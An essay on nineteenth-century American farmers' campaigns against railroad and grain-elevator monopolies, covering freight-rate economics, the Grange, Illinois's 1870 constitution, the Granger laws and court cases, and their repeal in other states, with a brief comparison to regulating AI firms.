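# Farmers' revolts against the railroads and what they teach about regulating AI firms

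## Why farmers turned against railroads and grain elevators

Between 1870 and the 1890s, American farmers fought a political campaign against the companies that carried and stored their crops. It began in the upper Mississippi Valley, where Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin limited railroad and warehouse charges in the early 1870s. The Supreme Court upheld these "Granger laws" in 1877, and in 1887 Congress passed an act creating the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory commission. *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* (Kanazawa and Noll, 1994) describes the 1887 act as the blueprint for later federal laws on electric power, communications and aviation.

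People who want to regulate newer industries often cite the railroads. A historian writing in The Conversation compared railroads with internet providers such as Verizon and Comcast, and people now make the same comparison with AI companies. The comparison may or may not fit, because the railroads' power over farmers came from particular facts about geography, the cost of track and the deals that towns had made to get it.

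### From the farm to the port

Before the railroads, a farmer or storekeeper on the prairie put grain in sacks, floated it down to St. Louis or carted it to Chicago, and often still owned those same sacks when they reached New Orleans or New York. *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), Cronon's history of Chicago and its hinterland, describes how much risk this left with the shipper. In 1844 John Burrows, a merchant in Davenport, Iowa, turned down fifty cents a bushel for a boatload of potatoes, hoping for two dollars in New Orleans, but sold them there for eight cents. Burrows could at least choose among boats and buyers. Hundreds of people, many with little capital, shared the work of moving grain on the St. Louis levee.

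By 1870 a farmer near a railroad hauled grain by wagon to the nearest country station and either sold it to a dealer or shipped it himself, loose, in a car that held about 325 bushels. The train took it to Chicago and stopped beside a grain elevator, a tall warehouse where a steam-driven belt of buckets lifted the grain to the top. Workers weighed it there and dropped it into bins. It then ran down chutes into a lake ship bound for Buffalo, and went on by canal or rail to New York and often to Europe. The machinery made grain much cheaper to handle. Moving a bushel from car to ship in Chicago cost half a cent, while moving it in sacks through St. Louis before the Civil War had cost six to eight cents more.

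Elevators could work this way only if they mixed different farmers' grain, so the Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, sorted wheat into grades. A farmer gave up his own wheat and got a receipt for the same quantity of the same grade, which he could trade much like a banknote. Spring wheat of 56 to 59 pounds a bushel was No. 2 and anything lighter was "Rejected", so an inspector's decision could change the price by ten cents a bushel, or $50 on a 500-bushel crop. Elevator operators could also profit by mixing grain of different grades. In Cronon's example, mixing 1,000 bushels weighing 59 pounds each with 1,000 weighing 55 produces 2,000 bushels of No. 2, worth $100 more than the two lots sold separately, and farmers thought that money belonged to them.

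Between Chicago and the sea, shippers could choose among lake vessels and several competing railroads, but most country towns had only one railroad and no navigable water. The railroad's station agent could also be a grain dealer. W. H. Boies, the Toledo, Peoria & Western's agent at Gridley, Illinois, dealt in grain on the side and built the town's first elevator in 1867, according to the McLean County Museum of History's *Getting Crops and Livestock to Market*. A farmer who tried to avoid the elevator might be told that no cars were available, according to the encyclopedia entry *Granger Movement*.

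Farmers had no choice in Chicago either. The city had seventeen elevators in 1870. Each took grain from one railroad under an exclusive contract, and the railroad got a percentage of the profits. Five partnerships ran all the large elevators, and the ten to fifteen people in them had such close financial ties that, in Cronon's account, they acted as a single bloc. In the 1860s the elevators usually charged two cents a bushel to receive grain, store it for twenty days and load it. That was only about 5 percent of the cost of getting grain to New York, and a Board of Trade committee found in 1866 that Buffalo's elevators charged as much. Still, the operators declared personal incomes of $30,000 to $100,000 a year, though Cronon lacks the cost data to say what rate of profit they made.

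### Why a short haul could cost more than a long one

The best-known grievance was long-haul, short-haul discrimination: charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line, usually because only the longer route has competition. It looks like plain extortion, and some of it was, but part of it follows from what railroads cost to run. Kanazawa and Noll write that cost as

C(q) = F + mq

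where q is the number of shipments in a year, F is the fixed cost of track and terminals, and m is the extra cost of one more shipment. F is large, and it stays the same if the trains run half empty. (The formula fails once a line gets so busy that trains hold each other up, but young lines had a long way to go before that.)

A hypothetical railroad runs 200 miles from a river city to Chicago, with farm stations halfway along. Its fixed costs are $100,000 a year. It carries 4,000 carloads a year from the river city, each adding $10 to its costs, and 4,000 from the farm stations, each adding $5. At the river city, it can charge no more than $15 a carload without losing the traffic to steamboats and a rival railroad. At the farm stations, the alternative is a long wagon trip, and the railroad earns the most by charging $30 a carload. Suppose for simplicity that farm traffic stays at 4,000 carloads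 at any price up to $30.

| Price per carload | Revenue, river city | Revenue, farm stations | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 from both | $60,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 | –$40,000 |
| $15 long haul, $25 short haul | $60,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 | $0 |
| $15 long haul, $30 short haul | $60,000 | $120,000 | $160,000 | $20,000 |
| No long haul, $30 short haul | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $0 |

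The river traffic brings in only $5 a carload above its running cost, but the railroad still gains by carrying it, because that $20,000 goes toward track it must pay for anyway. Farmers would gain nothing if the railroad gave the traffic up, because the break-even price at their stations would rise from $25 to $30. So in this example, $10 of the $15 gap pays for the track and the other $5 is monopoly profit. The farmer can't see that split, only that somebody else's carload goes twice as far for half the price.

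Actual rates were even harder to judge. The historian in The Conversation notes that most costs came from loading, unloading and transferring freight, so a short trip ought to cost more per mile than a long one, and even the best bookkeepers struggled to make sense of railway accounts. But costs didn't justify all rate discrimination. In 1883 the Northern Pacific raised its rates for O. A. Dodge's Idaho lumber company, which could then no longer compete with a rival reputedly owned by the railroad's executives and investors. Dodge could only ask whether they wanted to buy him out.

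Where several railroads met, the companies had the opposite problem. Once the track is built, a railroad does better carrying freight at any price above m than running the car empty. Two rivals in the invented river city could therefore push the rate from $15 toward $10, a rate that covers none of the track's cost. Railroads still built too much track. In 1886 the Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe and the Missouri Pacific laid parallel lines across western Kansas, about two miles apart for roughly 200 miles. After price wars of this kind, the companies turned to pools, agreements among competing railroads to divide traffic or revenue to keep rates up. When the members kept to the agreement, even a city with three railroads faced something close to a monopoly.

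### How towns paid for their own railroads

Many rural monopolies had local sponsors. The federal government gave public land to the states to pass on to railroad companies, and the states invited the companies to propose routes. There were never enough routes for every town, so towns competed for them by offering tax exemptions and cash. *The Agrarian Crusade* (Buck, 1920) describes how farmers and townships also bought railroad stock and bonds. Some farmers mortgaged their land to do it.

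This was less foolish than it later looked. In Kanazawa and Noll's model, a railroad will come a year earlier than it otherwise would if a subsidy S covers what the first year's traffic cannot. With F again as a yearly sum and P as the price per shipment, the smallest subsidy that works is

S = F – (P – m)q

Suppose a railroad line serving only farm towns has fixed costs of $100,000, charges $30 a carload, spends $5 on each and expects 3,000 carloads at first. Those carloads would contribute $75,000 toward the fixed costs, so the towns must cover the other $25,000 with a subsidy. If transport is worth an average of $40 a carload to its users, they gain $30,000 over what they pay in freight. After the subsidy, the towns are $5,000 better off, even at the monopoly price.

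Towns had less bargaining power once the track was built. Before construction, a town could choose what to offer and to which railroad. Afterward, it had spent its money, and a competing railroad would need its own track and quite possibly its own subsidy. The company could also leave. CBS News' *Grain Elevators Connect Farmer & Customer*, an account of the grain company Cargill's early years, mentions a booming town called Conover that people renamed "Goneover" after the railway dismantled its station and moved it.

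Farmers' other protections weakened too. States had written price ceilings into railroad charters and land-grant agreements in the 1850s, but costs then fell with better technology, heavier traffic and the deflation after the Civil War, until the ceilings were too high to constrain rates. Competition pushed long-haul rates below the ceilings, but nothing did the same for short hauls. Shippers could once sue over unjustified rate differences in the county courthouse, before local jurors, but from 1863 onward Congress and the Supreme Court moved nearly all such suits to federal courts, usually in the distant state capital. Farmers' investments in the railroads often went bad as well. When railroads merged or went into receivership, farmers' shares could lose most or all of their value, but farmers still had to pay their mortgages, the higher taxes that funded the township's own shares, and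 the freight rates.

The railroads had a reasonable answer to some of this. Kanazawa and Noll point out that companies competed for these routes, and so built early and at a loss, counting on monopoly profits later. On that view, high rates in 1870 repaid investors for the early losses, and a state that then cut the rates took away income they had relied on. The argument is strongest where the bidding was honest and the towns guessed their own growth about right, but often neither was true. Kanazawa and Noll also report corruption scandals over route selection and towns that promised more than they could afford.

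### Falling rates and angry farmers

Freight rates fell over much of this period, as did prices in general, which makes the revolt somewhat puzzling. In *The Economics of American Farm Unrest, 1865-1900*, Stewart finds that the evidence for most of the farmers' complaints is weak. Crop prices fell, but only about as much as other prices. Interest rates were two to three percentage points higher on the frontier than in the Northeast, but lenders had reason to charge more because so many borrowers defaulted. Deflation did make debts more burdensome, but the typical mortgage ran for less than five years, so borrowers could often anticipate it.

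The complaint about railroads holds up better. Freight mattered to farmers as a share of the crop's price. If the rate falls from 30 cents a bushel to 20 while wheat falls from $1.20 to 80 cents, the railroad still takes a quarter. The economic historian Robert Higgs found in 1970 that rates fell little relative to farm prices between 1865 and 1900, and that the balance began to shift in the farmers' favor only in the 1890s. Mark Aldrich, using different data, found in 1980 that rates relative to crop prices fell in the 1870s and then rose through the 1880s and mid-1890s, according to the notes to *Creative Destruction*, a chapter of Richard White's *Railroaded*. The Granger laws date from the 1870s, so if average rates were falling relative to crop prices then, they were probably not the main grievance.

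Stewart reports that most economic historians now attribute the unrest to risk. Farmers who had once largely fed themselves had come to depend on lenders, a railroad and the world price of grain. Robert McGuire compared fourteen northern states between 1866 and 1909 and found that unrest was closely tied to swings in prices, yields and incomes. James Stock found more unrest where foreclosures were common. Buck, writing much earlier, made a similar argument about the Panic of 1873. He thought that when loans became scarce, farmers looked for a single cause of all their misfortunes and blamed the corporations, especially the railroads.

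I find nothing in the risk studies, however, that clears the railroads of discrimination.

Those studies compare whole states over four decades, so they are better evidence on which farmers rebelled than on whether a given station's rates were fair. Kanazawa and Noll say contemporary accounts and later research agree that most rural shippers paid more for short hauls than others paid for long hauls on routes where railroads competed. Average rates can fall while rates stay the same at a station served by only one railroad. Buck tells of Iowa farmers who burned corn as fuel because at fifteen cents a bushel it was cheaper than coal, while the same corn sold for a dollar in the East.

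### The Grange

Farmers were badly placed to do anything about this. They lived far apart, and each had a reason to leave the campaigning to others, since a lower freight rate would help those who stayed home just as much. The organization that helped many of them overcome this problem was not founded to fight railroads.

Oliver Hudson Kelley, a clerk in the federal agricultural bureau, toured the South in 1866 and decided that isolation kept farmers using old methods. Kelley was a Freemason and proposed a secret fraternal order modeled on the Masons. His niece, Carrie Hall, persuaded him to admit women as full members. With five other government clerks and a fruit grower, he founded the Patrons of Husbandry in Washington on December 4, 1867. Its lodges were called Granges, and people soon called the whole order the Grange. Each lodge had a Lecturer who arranged a talk or a paper for every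 meeting. Men generally paid three dollars to join and women fifty cents.

At first, hardly anyone joined the Grange. Kelley sold charters in Harrisburg, Columbus and Chicago that led to nothing, and the first lasting lodge was in the small town of Fredonia, New York. Membership began to grow in Minnesota, where local members rewrote the order's circulars to stress cheaper buying and protection against corporations. By early 1874 the Grange had about half a million members. Stewart notes that most farm groups of the period excluded Black farmers.

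Cooperatives were a large part of the Grange's appeal. Local Granges sent bulk orders to manufacturers, opened stores and ran creameries and elevators. The Iowa Grange bought a patent and built some 250 harvesters in 1874 to sell at about half the usual price, but the factory failed the next year and bankrupted the state Grange. While they lasted, the cooperatives gave farmers a reason to join because the savings went mainly to members, whereas a freight law would also help farmers who hadn't joined. Stewart found that a later organization, the Farmers' Alliance in Dakota, attracted members with the same kind of benefit.

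The Grange officially stayed out of party politics. J. W. A. Wright, first Master of the California State Grange, wrote its Declaration of Purposes, which the national body adopted at St. Louis on February 11, 1874. The Palimpsest, an Iowa history magazine, reprints a passage that says "We are not enemies of the railroads" and forbids any Grange to nominate candidates or even discuss their merits. But members kept their rights as citizens, and in Iowa and Minnesota they got around the rule by meeting "outside the gate" to adopt platforms and pick candidates. In Illinois, openly political farmers' clubs did much of this work. Buck thinks the Grange still made the railroad laws possible, because it taught isolated and suspicious people to trust one another.

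The farmers' legal case rested on the old idea of a common carrier, a business legally bound to serve all comers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Minnesota's constitution already placed railroads under that duty. Many jurists replied that a railroad was a private business, and that a state had no more right to set its rates than to set the price of a spool of thread. Even where the duty applied, it did not specify a rate, and a farmer with one carload of wheat could hardly prove what it cost to move. Farmers therefore demanded a railroad commission, a permanent public body that investigates railroads and, in its strong form, sets their rates. Michigan had created a forerunner in 1857, but its board only negotiated the terms of land grants and had no power over rates once the trains were running.

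"AI firms" needs a definition too, since it covers several kinds of business. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI systems and sell access to them; those with the most capable models are called frontier AI firms. Cloud and chip suppliers provide the computing that developers need. Amazon and Microsoft rent it out, and Nvidia designs the specialized chips. Data center builders put up the buildings that house the computers, which use a lot of local land and power. Some companies do several of these things, and Google does all of them. A household beside a data center, a start-up renting computing power and an office worker using a chatbot depend on AI firms in different ways, and it is unclear which of them, if any, is in the position of a farmer whose local station was served by only one railroad.

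## Illinois, 1870–1873: a constitution, a commission and grain elevator rates

Illinois farmers got a railroad commission in 1871, after most of a decade of failed attempts. Legislators regularly introduced railroad bills through the 1860s with strong support from shippers, but only one passed, a weak act in 1869. Governor John M. Palmer vetoed a stronger bill that year because he thought it unconstitutional. Kanazawa and Noll blame many of these defeats on the argument that rate regulation would break the state's contracts with the railroads and stop investors from building more.

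### Why a charter counted as a contract

The contract argument rested on *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a corporate charter was a contract between the state and the corporation. The federal Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the obligation of contracts", so a state could not change a charter without the company's consent. Railroad charters often let the company set its own tolls, and the companies argued that a law capping those tolls took back a right the state had already granted.

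States could protect themselves with a reservation clause, a provision in the charter or state constitution that kept the state's power to change charters later. Iowa adopted one in 1857 that let two-thirds of each house amend or repeal any corporate charter. But a reservation clause covered only charters granted after it. When Ohio banned tax exemptions for corporations and then taxed companies whose older charters had exempted them, the Supreme Court struck down the taxes. Illinois had the same problem because its farmers were complaining about railroads it had chartered long before.

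The rule had an economic purpose. Once a railroad had laid its track, a state could push rates far below what investors had counted on, and the trains would keep running as long as the rates covered operating costs. Kanazawa and Noll describe a better bargain for both sides, in which the town pays for the track, the railroad charges only its operating costs, and a regulator adjusts the price as those costs change. No railroad could safely accept that bargain without a firm promise that the state would not later seize its capital by setting low rates. A fixed charter was cruder, but investors could rely on it.

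### The convention changes its mind

In December 1869, delegates met in Springfield to rewrite the state constitution. Of the 88 who served at some point, 56 were lawyers. According to *The Industrial State* (Bogart and Thompson, 1920), most delegates at first saw competition as the only remedy for high rates. Robert P. Hanna of Wayne County wanted the state to attract capital for competing lines. Joseph Medill, a Chicago newspaperman, said he had studied the question for years and could not think of a statute that would stop railroads from overcharging.

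Reuben Benjamin, a lawyer from Bloomington, changed the debate near the end of the convention. He argued that the state had created railroad corporations for the public good and had lent them eminent domain, its own power to take private land. The legislature could therefore regulate their rates just as it regulated tolls on bridges and ferries, and no earlier legislature could sign that power away in a charter. He cited case after case, and Medill reversed his position. Medill now held that any power to charge extortionate rates was void, and he recalled that "the ground swell of the masses" had overturned high court decisions before. Another delegate, William Pierce, wanted the convention to overrule the courts on charters and called for "a new deal and new decision on this subject".

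The delegates debated the railroad article for four days in May 1870. Bogart and Thompson call the final vote rather close. Kanazawa and Noll went through the roll calls and found that about three-quarters of the delegates favored keeping mandatory rate ceilings, and under two-thirds favored making railroads serve everyone who asked.

### What the constitution required

Article XI declared all railroads in the state, including those already built, to be public highways and ordered the legislature to set "reasonable maximum rates" for passengers and freight. It also ordered laws against unjust discrimination and extortion, with penalties up to the loss of a company's property and franchises (its legal rights to operate). A railroad could not merge with a parallel or competing line. It had to keep public records of who owned its stock, send the state a sworn annual report, and draw a majority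 of its directors from Illinois residents. It could issue stock only for money, labor or property it had received. The state could take a railroad company's property and franchises as it could take an individual's land, with a jury deciding the compensation.

Article XIII addressed the grain farmers' complaints about elevators almost one by one. Railroads had to weigh grain where they loaded it and were responsible for delivering the full amount. They had to deliver it to any elevator their cars could reach and let new elevators connect to their tracks, which targeted the exclusive contracts between Chicago's railroads and elevators. Elevator operators in cities of at least 100,000 people, which meant Chicago, had to post sworn weekly statements of how much grain they held in each grade and which receipts were outstanding. They could not mix separately shipped lots of different grades without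 the owner's consent. Anyone holding a receipt could inspect the grain and the books. The article also required the legislature to provide for grain inspection and the courts to interpret the whole text liberally in favor of "producers and shippers".

None of this solved the contract problem, because the old charters were still contracts and a state constitution cannot override the federal one. But the convention had taken the choice away from the legislature, and a governor would find it harder to veto a law that the constitution required, so the railroads would have to make their case in court.

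### How the counties voted

The delegates submitted eight contentious articles separately, including those on railroads and warehouses, so that voters could reject an unpopular one without rejecting the whole constitution. Voters approved all eight. Kanazawa and Noll used the county returns on the railroad article to work out what people expected regulation to do. They compared three theories that each predict a different pattern of support.

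| Expected effect of regulation | No railroad | One railroad | A few railroads | Full competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps railroads run a cartel | Mild opposition | Opposition | Stronger opposition | Strongest opposition |
| Lowers monopoly rates but allows a fair profit (public interest) | Mild support | Strongest support | Support | Mild opposition |
| Sets rates too low to repay investors (expropriation) | Opposition | Strongest support | Support | Weaker support |

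The first column is the most useful for telling the theories apart. Under public-interest regulation, a county without a railroad might wait longer for one or pay a larger subsidy to get it, but it would avoid monopoly prices once the railroad arrived. If investors expected to lose their capital, the county might get no railroad. A county with full competition, by contrast, already had low rates, so public-interest regulation would bring it little except the cost of running the system.

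Kanazawa and Noll studied 101 counties, leaving out Cook County, which contains Chicago. To measure access to railroads, they divided each county into nine-square-mile blocks and calculated the share that a line crossed. They also measured farming, coal mining, river ports, railroad competition and the Republican share of the 1868 presidential vote. They used a statistical model to estimate how support would change if one characteristic went from its lowest to its highest value while the others stayed at their averages.

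| County characteristic | Predicted "yes" vote at lowest value | At highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Access to railroads | 78.2% | 89.5% |
| More railroads than its access would suggest | 67.6% | 91.3% |
| Grain grown per farm | 76.7% | 92.2% |
| Farms per person | 77.1% | 89.6% |
| Coal output | 83.3% | 96.0% |
| Republican vote in 1868 | 63.7% | 97.0% |

The model predicts a majority for regulation in every case, and in the actual vote the article won at least two-thirds of the vote in every county. These results are very hard to reconcile with the cartel theory, which predicts opposition everywhere. Support was strongest among the people with the most freight to ship. Kanazawa and Noll conclude that the public-interest theory fits best, meaning that voters wanted lower rates and did not think regulation would stop worthwhile railroads from being built. Their best evidence is the 78.2 percent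 support predicted for counties with no railroad, because those counties had the most to lose if investors fled.

Several of their results do not fit that reading. Support should have fallen as competition increased, but it rose, as the second row of the table shows. Kanazawa and Noll acknowledge that this fits expropriation better. They suggest that a county with little track and one railroad held two groups of voters, some eager to cut the railroad's rates and others still hoping for a line of their own. Counties with real competition should also have been mildly opposed, but they voted yes by large margins. Kanazawa and Noll attribute this to altruism, since these voters gave up little by helping farmers elsewhere. A simpler explanation may be that the article also banned mergers between competing railroads, which gave a county with several of them a selfish reason to vote for it. One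 result does support their reading, because support was about eight points lower in counties with a port on the Mississippi, where shippers already had an alternative to the railroad. But people who worked on the river may have voted no because they feared that cheaper rail freight would take their business.

The delegates' votes are even harder to reconcile with the public-interest theory. On a motion to strike out the rate ceilings, a Republican delegate from an area without railroads had an estimated 21 percent chance of voting to keep them, and a Democrat less than 9 percent. In areas with the most track, both estimates are above 95 percent. Between a quarter and a third of the delegates voted against what large majorities of their constituents wanted. Kanazawa and Noll think the railroads had more influence over delegates than over voters, and had persuaded delegates from unserved areas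 that regulation would keep railroads from coming. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 66 votes. Party also made a larger difference in the referendum than any economic measure, so some people voted yes for reasons other than freight.

### The laws of 1871

In the first legislature under the new constitution, 65 members formed a Legislative Farmers' Club. The Grange had little to do with it. Bogart and Thompson count only eight local Granges in Illinois at the start of 1872, when the state already had its constitution and its first set of laws. Another 761 opened in 1873. "Granger laws" is therefore a misleading name for what Illinois did in 1870 and 1871, and Kanazawa and Noll seem to be wrong to date the Grange's political importance in the state to the late 1860s.

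The legislature created the Railroad and Warehouse Commission in 1871. According to a 1904 order by the Board of Railroad and Warehouse Commissioners, the governor approved the act on April 13 and it took effect on July 1. Only Massachusetts had a railroad commission at the time, and no state had one for warehouses. The three Illinois commissioners collected reports from the railroads and could take them to court. Bogart and Thompson say in one chapter that the commission could set maximum rates from the start, and in another that it had little authority over passenger fares. The second account is more plausible for 1871, because the legislature had written the main rate rules into the statutes.

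Sources also disagree about the date of the warehouse act. Kanazawa and Noll date it to 1873, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) quotes the text and gives the date of approval as April 25, 1871. The act put Chicago's large elevators in "class A", for warehouses in big cities that mixed different owners' grain. Their operators needed a license from the county's circuit court and had to post a $10,000 bond guaranteeing that they would obey the law. The fine for operating without a license was at least $100 a day. Each January, operators had to publish their rates in a newspaper, and they could not raise them during the year or charge some customers more than others.

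The act also capped those rates. An elevator could charge no more than two cents a bushel for the first thirty days, including receiving and delivering the grain, and half a cent for each additional fifteen days. Elevators could charge more for damp grain. A farmer storing 500 bushels would pay at most $10 for one month and $15 for two. The law kept the elevators' usual price of the 1860s and added ten days of storage, so the cap was hardly confiscatory.

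The freight act, which took effect on July 1, was much harsher. It used 1870 rates as its standard. Railroads had to charge less for a short haul than for a longer one, and the same amount for equal distances anywhere on their lines. Anyone harmed by a violation could recover $1,000 plus a lawyer's fee, and a railroad that willfully broke the law would forfeit its franchises.

### Open defiance

Nearly all the railroads sent in the reports the commission asked for, usually under protest, but kept charging what they liked. Farmers responded by boarding trains, offering the legal fare and refusing to pay more. Some conductors let them ride for nothing. At Rantoul, a crew switched a carload of them onto a siding and left without them. On another train, the farmers drew revolvers and bowie knives when the crew tried to throw them off. In April 1873 the Illinois State Farmers' Association endorsed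 the legal-fare riders and asked the state to defend any the railroads sued. It also wanted a law making it a crime for state officials to accept free railroad passes.

The elevator firm of Munn & Scott, which ran the Northwestern Elevator in Chicago, defied the warehouse act, and on June 29, 1872, the state charged it with operating without a license. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account of the agreed facts, the firm had no license or bond, and its 1872 rates were above the ceiling. The firm also admitted that Chicago's elevators agreed on their rates with one another every year. Its lawyers explained that taking out a license might have forfeited its right to challenge the law. The trial court fined the firm $100, and it appealed up to the U.S. Supreme Court, where it lost.

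The first important railroad cases went badly for the state. In August 1871 a passenger named Stephen Moore sued the Illinois Central for charging him more than the legal fare. He lost, and in *Moore v. Illinois Central Railroad* (1873) the Illinois Supreme Court found that his evidence did not establish a case under the fare law and declined to say whether it was constitutional.

### The defeat that fixed the law

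The commission picked a stronger case against the Chicago & Alton. The railroad charged $5.65 per thousand feet to carry lumber 110 miles from Chicago to Lexington, but only $5.00 to carry it 126 miles to Bloomington. It said the Lexington rate was reasonable and the Bloomington rate was unreasonably low because it had to compete there with the Illinois Central. A county court ruled for the state and stripped the company of its franchises.

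In January 1873 the Illinois Supreme Court reversed that judgment, but Chief Justice Charles Lawrence's opinion in *Chicago & Alton R.R. v. People ex rel. Koerner* gave the farmers most of what they needed. Lawrence declined to decide whether the state could set maximum rates. He held that the state could forbid unjust discrimination even if a charter was a contract, because common carriers had been bound for centuries not to discriminate unjustly and the railroad had accepted that duty along with its charter. He also held that competition at Bloomington did not justify charging Lexington more.

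The act failed because it banned every difference in rates, just or unjust, and gave the railroad no chance to explain. Lawrence pointed out that in some seasons more freight left Chicago than came back, so empty cars piled up at East St. Louis. A low rate on the return trip filled them, and forbidding it would help nobody. The penalty also troubled him, because a company could lose millions of dollars by forfeiting its franchises for a first offense. He advised the legislature to treat a higher charge for a shorter haul as evidence of unjust discrimination, which the railroad could try to rebut before a jury, and to raise fines with repeated offenses before taking away a company's franchises.

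Lawrence accepted in this opinion that freight in those otherwise empty cars could help pay for the track, but he rejected the same reasoning for competing towns. He thought that if the Bloomington rate really was too low, Lexington must be making up the loss. But the Bloomington lumber may also have helped pay for the track, and losing it to the Illinois Central would have left Lexington no better off. His rule was still workable as law, because the state didn't have to prove what a fair rate was when the railroad held all the figures.

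Farmers, who saw only that they had lost, forced Governor John Beveridge to withdraw his nominees for the commission and accept theirs. In the 1873 judicial elections they replaced Lawrence with Alfred Craig, who had supported railroad regulation at the convention. But the legislature largely followed Lawrence's advice. Its new act of May 2, 1873 forbade unreasonable rates as well as unjust discrimination, and it let railroads defend themselves. In May 1874 the state sued the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy under the act, and nineteen of the twenty counts were for extortion, according to the Illinois Supreme Court's *Chicago, Burlington & Quincy R. R. v. People* (1875). In 1880 the same court settled, for the state courts, the charter question that had stopped Palmer in 1869. In *Illinois Central Railroad v. People*, it upheld the 1873 act, ruling that a charter was a contract but did not protect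 a railroad from laws against extortion.

### Railroad building under regulation

Opponents had warned that regulation would stop railroad construction. Kanazawa and Noll tested this warning by comparing the four Granger states with Indiana, Michigan, Missouri and Nebraska, using figures Charles Detrick published in 1903. From 1871 to 1873, track mileage grew 44.5 percent in the Granger states and 45.4 percent in the other four. In 1874 and 1875, when all four Granger states had rate laws, it grew 6 percent there and 4.1 percent in the others. In Illinois, mileage grew 37 percent from 1871 to 1873 and 11.8 percent from 1873 to 1875, compared with 17 percent and 8.6 percent in Indiana. Railroads' net earnings also grew faster in the Granger states than in the other four between 1873 and 1876.

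Minnesota was the exception. Its railroad mileage grew 79 percent from 1871 to 1873 but only 2.1 percent under its rate law, and growth picked up after repeal. Kanazawa and Noll can't explain the slowdown, because railroads kept building in Wisconsin under a stricter law, and Minnesota's railroads earned 80 percent more in the year of regulation.

The comparison with neighboring states is reassuring because the Panic of 1873 cut construction everywhere, but it can't settle the matter. Railroads took time to finance and build, so some of the track that opened in 1874 probably reflected decisions made before the strictest laws. The Illinois boom of 1871–1873 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kanazawa and Noll treat those years as a time before permanent regulation, but the 1871 freight act was already in force, with its threat of forfeiture. The commission also reported for 1871 that towns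 were hurrying to get lines built before the subsidies they had voted expired, while older companies built to keep rivals out. A railroad rushing to collect a subsidy may build even if it is worried about future rates.

### A cautious commission

Illinois kept its system, while Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin repealed or weakened theirs within a few years. Kanazawa and Noll don't explain the difference. The strength of the Grange can't explain it, because in September 1874 Illinois had 376 Granges per 100,000 farm people, against 540 in Minnesota and 806 in Iowa. A likelier reason is that the Illinois constitution required the legislature to have rate laws, so it could not simply repeal them when the farmers' movement faded.

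The railroads also had less and less reason to fight the commission. According to Bogart and Thompson, it set its maximum rates high enough to leave companies considerable freedom, and it usually acted as an arbitrator, although the law seemed to call for a prosecutor. In 1880 it handled 47 formal complaints, 25 of them about extortion and 13 about unjust discrimination, and the railroads promptly accepted the rulings that went against them. By 1884 the number of formal complaints had fallen to three. Bogart and Thompson give much of the credit to competition, which was lowering rates anyway. When corn prices fell in the mid-1880s, the commission refused farmers' request for a general cut in freight rates.

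The commission's maximum rates had apparently become loose by December 1881, when a committee of the Illinois Railway Freight Association, a group of railroads that tried to fix rates within the state, proposed using them as the association's minimum. The cartel theory doesn't explain why people voted for regulation in 1870, but by 1881 some railroads were evidently trying to use it to fix rates. The commission lasted until 1913, when a new body with wider powers replaced it. SNAC's *Illinois. Public Utilities Commission*, an archival guide, lists among the new body's duties the regulation of rate increases, company accounts and the sale of stocks and bonds.

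## Wisconsin, Iowa and Minnesota, 1874–1878: rate laws passed and undone

Wisconsin, Iowa and Minnesota all passed strong rate laws in 1874. Minnesota gave up its law in 1875, Wisconsin in 1876 and Iowa in 1878, even though the courts had upheld nearly all the laws of this kind that railroads challenged.

### The laws of 1874

Wisconsin's rate law was the strictest of the three. A coalition of Democrats, reform Republicans and Grangers won the governorship in 1873 and in March 1874 passed the Potter Law, named for the Republican state senator who introduced it. The law, titled *An Act relating to railroads, express and telegraph companies*, divided the railroads into three classes. The three largest companies could charge passengers up to three cents a mile, and smaller ones up to three and a half or four. For grain in carloads, the six companies in the top two classes could charge up to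 six cents per hundred pounds for the first 25 miles, four cents for the next 25, and two cents for each further 25 miles up to 200. A bushel of wheat weighs about 60 pounds, so the most these companies could charge was 8.4 cents a bushel for 100 miles and 13.2 cents for 200.

The Potter Law capped rates for both short and long hauls but, unlike the Illinois act of 1871, did not forbid a railroad to charge more for a short haul than for a long one. A railroad that overcharged lost its right to any payment for the trip, and the shipper could recover three times the excess. Justices of the peace, the lowest local judges, could hear claims of up to $200. Three commissioners, who could not own railroad stocks or bonds, could lower the caps if they thought a company could bear it, but could not raise them. The law did not apply to freight that came from outside Wisconsin and was only crossing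 the state.

Iowa's governor, Cyrus Carpenter, signed a law setting maximum fares and freight rates on March 23, 1874. It had passed the House 93 to 4 and the Senate 39 to 9, according to Throne's *The Repeal of the Iowa Granger Law, 1878*. The law grouped railroads by earnings per mile and set the lowest maximums for those that earned the most. Miller's *Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad Company v. Iowa* explains that these maximums roughly matched the low rates on freight bound for Chicago, so railroads would have to carry local freight at long-haul rates. The Chicago, Burlington & Quincy (the Burlington) estimated that its local rates were about a fourth above the maximums. It expected to lose $421,000 a year, after net earnings of just over $1 million the year before.

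Iowa created no commission to enforce its rate law. The state could sue only after twenty taxpayers in a county had complained, and the legislature gave the governor $10,000 to enforce the law against five large railroads.

Minnesota's 1871 law set fixed limits on rates, and the railroads fought it in court. In 1874 the state instead created a Railroad Board of Commissioners to set maximum rates. Kanazawa and Noll call the 1874 statute tough, but Miller notes that it let courts decide whether a rate was reasonable. The railroads didn't challenge it in the lawsuits that reached the U.S. Supreme Court. They expected a respectful hearing from judges and from boards that judges supervised, but not from a legislature.

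### How the railroads fought back

Alexander Mitchell, president of the Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul, told Wisconsin's governor that the Potter Law was "confiscation". *The Effects of the Granger Acts* (Detrick 1903) quotes his estimate that it would cut freight rates by about 25 percent and take over three-quarters of the company's net income. Both figures could be right, because a railroad's running costs don't fall when its rates do. A company that keeps $32 of every $100 it collects loses 78 percent of that if it collects $25 less. But the company's average freight charge fell 16 percent, from 2.50 cents per ton-mile in 1873 to 2.10 cents in 1875. The average for six large railroads in the region, including Mitchell's, fell 10 percent. The law may explain part of the company's larger drop, though these averages mix Wisconsin traffic with traffic in other states.

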